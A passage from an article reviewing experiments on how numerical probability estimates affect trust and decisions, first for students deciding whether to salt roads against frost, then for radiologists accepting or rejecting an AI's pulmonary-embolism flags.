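| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

The groups that made better decisions also reported more trust. But students who saw probabilities were the most likely to leave the roads unsalted when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%. About 20 of them said they had used a cut-off based on the chance of frost, and their cut-offs averaged 31%. Only two of the 226 students asked about their strategy mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The students who saw probabilities seem to have understood them but set their cut-off too high, and better calibration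 wouldn't correct that.

### What forecast errors did

Larger errors lowered trust and increased the shortfall in every group. Much of the extra shortfall arose because mistakes cost more. With small errors, the average chance of frost was about 25%, and at that chance leaving the roads unsalted cost $485 more than salting them. With large errors, the average chance was 36%, and the same mistake cost $1,160.

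A fairer comparison uses only the nights on which salting was the right choice whether forecast errors were small or large. On these nights, students who saw probabilities or frequencies salted 64% of the time when errors were small and 72% when they were large. Among the other students, the share fell from 63% to 58%. Numerical estimates therefore kept people salting when the temperature forecasts became less accurate.

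Trust was higher in the groups given numerical estimates, but the drop in trust with larger errors was not significantly smaller than in the other groups. LeClerc describes the estimates as insulation against distrust, but the results support this more for decisions than for trust ratings.

Students who started with the inaccurate forecasts partly regained their trust when the forecasts improved, although LeClerc also concludes that lost trust could not be regained. Their rating rose from 2.02 during the inaccurate period to 2.36 for the later, more accurate forecasts. Students who saw the accurate forecasts first rated them 2.86. The first group's later decisions were also worse, and numerical estimates no longer gave a clear advantage.

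In another experiment, the link between trust and decisions was weaker. Students who saw both the probability and the advice lost about $87 less per night than those who saw only the temperature, but the two groups' trust was almost the same (2.47 and 2.43).

### More trust in worse advice

A later experiment by LeClerc, with 354 students in the analysis, separated trust in the advice from the quality of the advice. Salting was now worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 20%, but the advice recommended it at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. A higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but more unexpected frosts. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of frost.

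| Advice to salt from | False alarms | Trust (1–6) | Compliance | Final budget if always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 | $0 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students who saw the advice made decisions that matched it no more often than those of students who never saw it. Trust was highest for the advice with the fewest false alarms, even though anyone who always followed it would have finished with nothing. The students did not follow it more than the other advice, so their behaviour was more sensible than their trust ratings suggested. However, the differences in trust among the last three groups were small.

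Adding the probability raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and improved decisions. The probability let students see when the advice was too cautious or not cautious enough.

These participants were all students, with an average age of about 19, not road managers. Joslyn (2021) summarises related work in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* and reports that numerical estimates also help people without higher education. That makes the results more relevant to public forecasts, but it doesn't show how people behave when a mistake could cause an accident.

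### Two years of hospital scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records of more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists from a hospital system that gradually introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism. This is a blockage in a lung artery, usually caused by a blood clot. The results concern whether the AI flagged a scan, not a graded risk score, and the calibration of any underlying probability is unknown.

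Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the positive findings to accepting nearly all of them. These records come from decisions about real patients, over a period that few experiments could cover.

The high agreement is consistent with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. They would often have reached the same answer without seeing the AI's, particularly on negative findings if most scans show no embolism.

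The records can't show why rejections fell. The radiologists may have learnt when to believe the AI, or simply become more willing to accept its findings. The AI or the mix of patients may have changed. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled over the period, which may have left less time to question a finding.

A lower rejection rate is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 scans for embolism and is right about 880 of them. If radiologists reject exactly the 120 mistakes, they reject 12% and get every flagged scan right. If they reject 120 scans at random, they also reject 12%, but they dismiss about 106 real embolisms and accept about 106 of the AI's mistakes. Telling these two situations apart requires a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the radiologist's decision. Hospitals often lack one, because doctors order further tests mainly for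 patients who already seem ill.

Mortality did not change, but most patients' survival doesn't depend on whether the radiologist accepted the AI's finding, so even a meaningful change in diagnostic accuracy might not affect the overall death rate.

These records also cannot show what better calibration would have done. If an AI only flags scans, recalibrating its underlying score may change nothing that radiologists see. Suppose it flags every scan with a score above 60%, and recalibration turns a score of 60% into 40%. If the hospital moves the cut-off to 40%, the AI still flags the same scans. Recalibration matters to the radiologist only if it changes which scans the AI flags or if the screen shows the probability.

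Neither of the 2026 radiology studies compared calibrated with uncalibrated outputs. A hospital system could make that comparison by introducing recalibrated probabilities at different sites on different dates, without changing the model's ranking of patients. Researchers would need the score each radiologist saw, the decision they made, and an independent diagnosis for a random sample of scans, including those on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.
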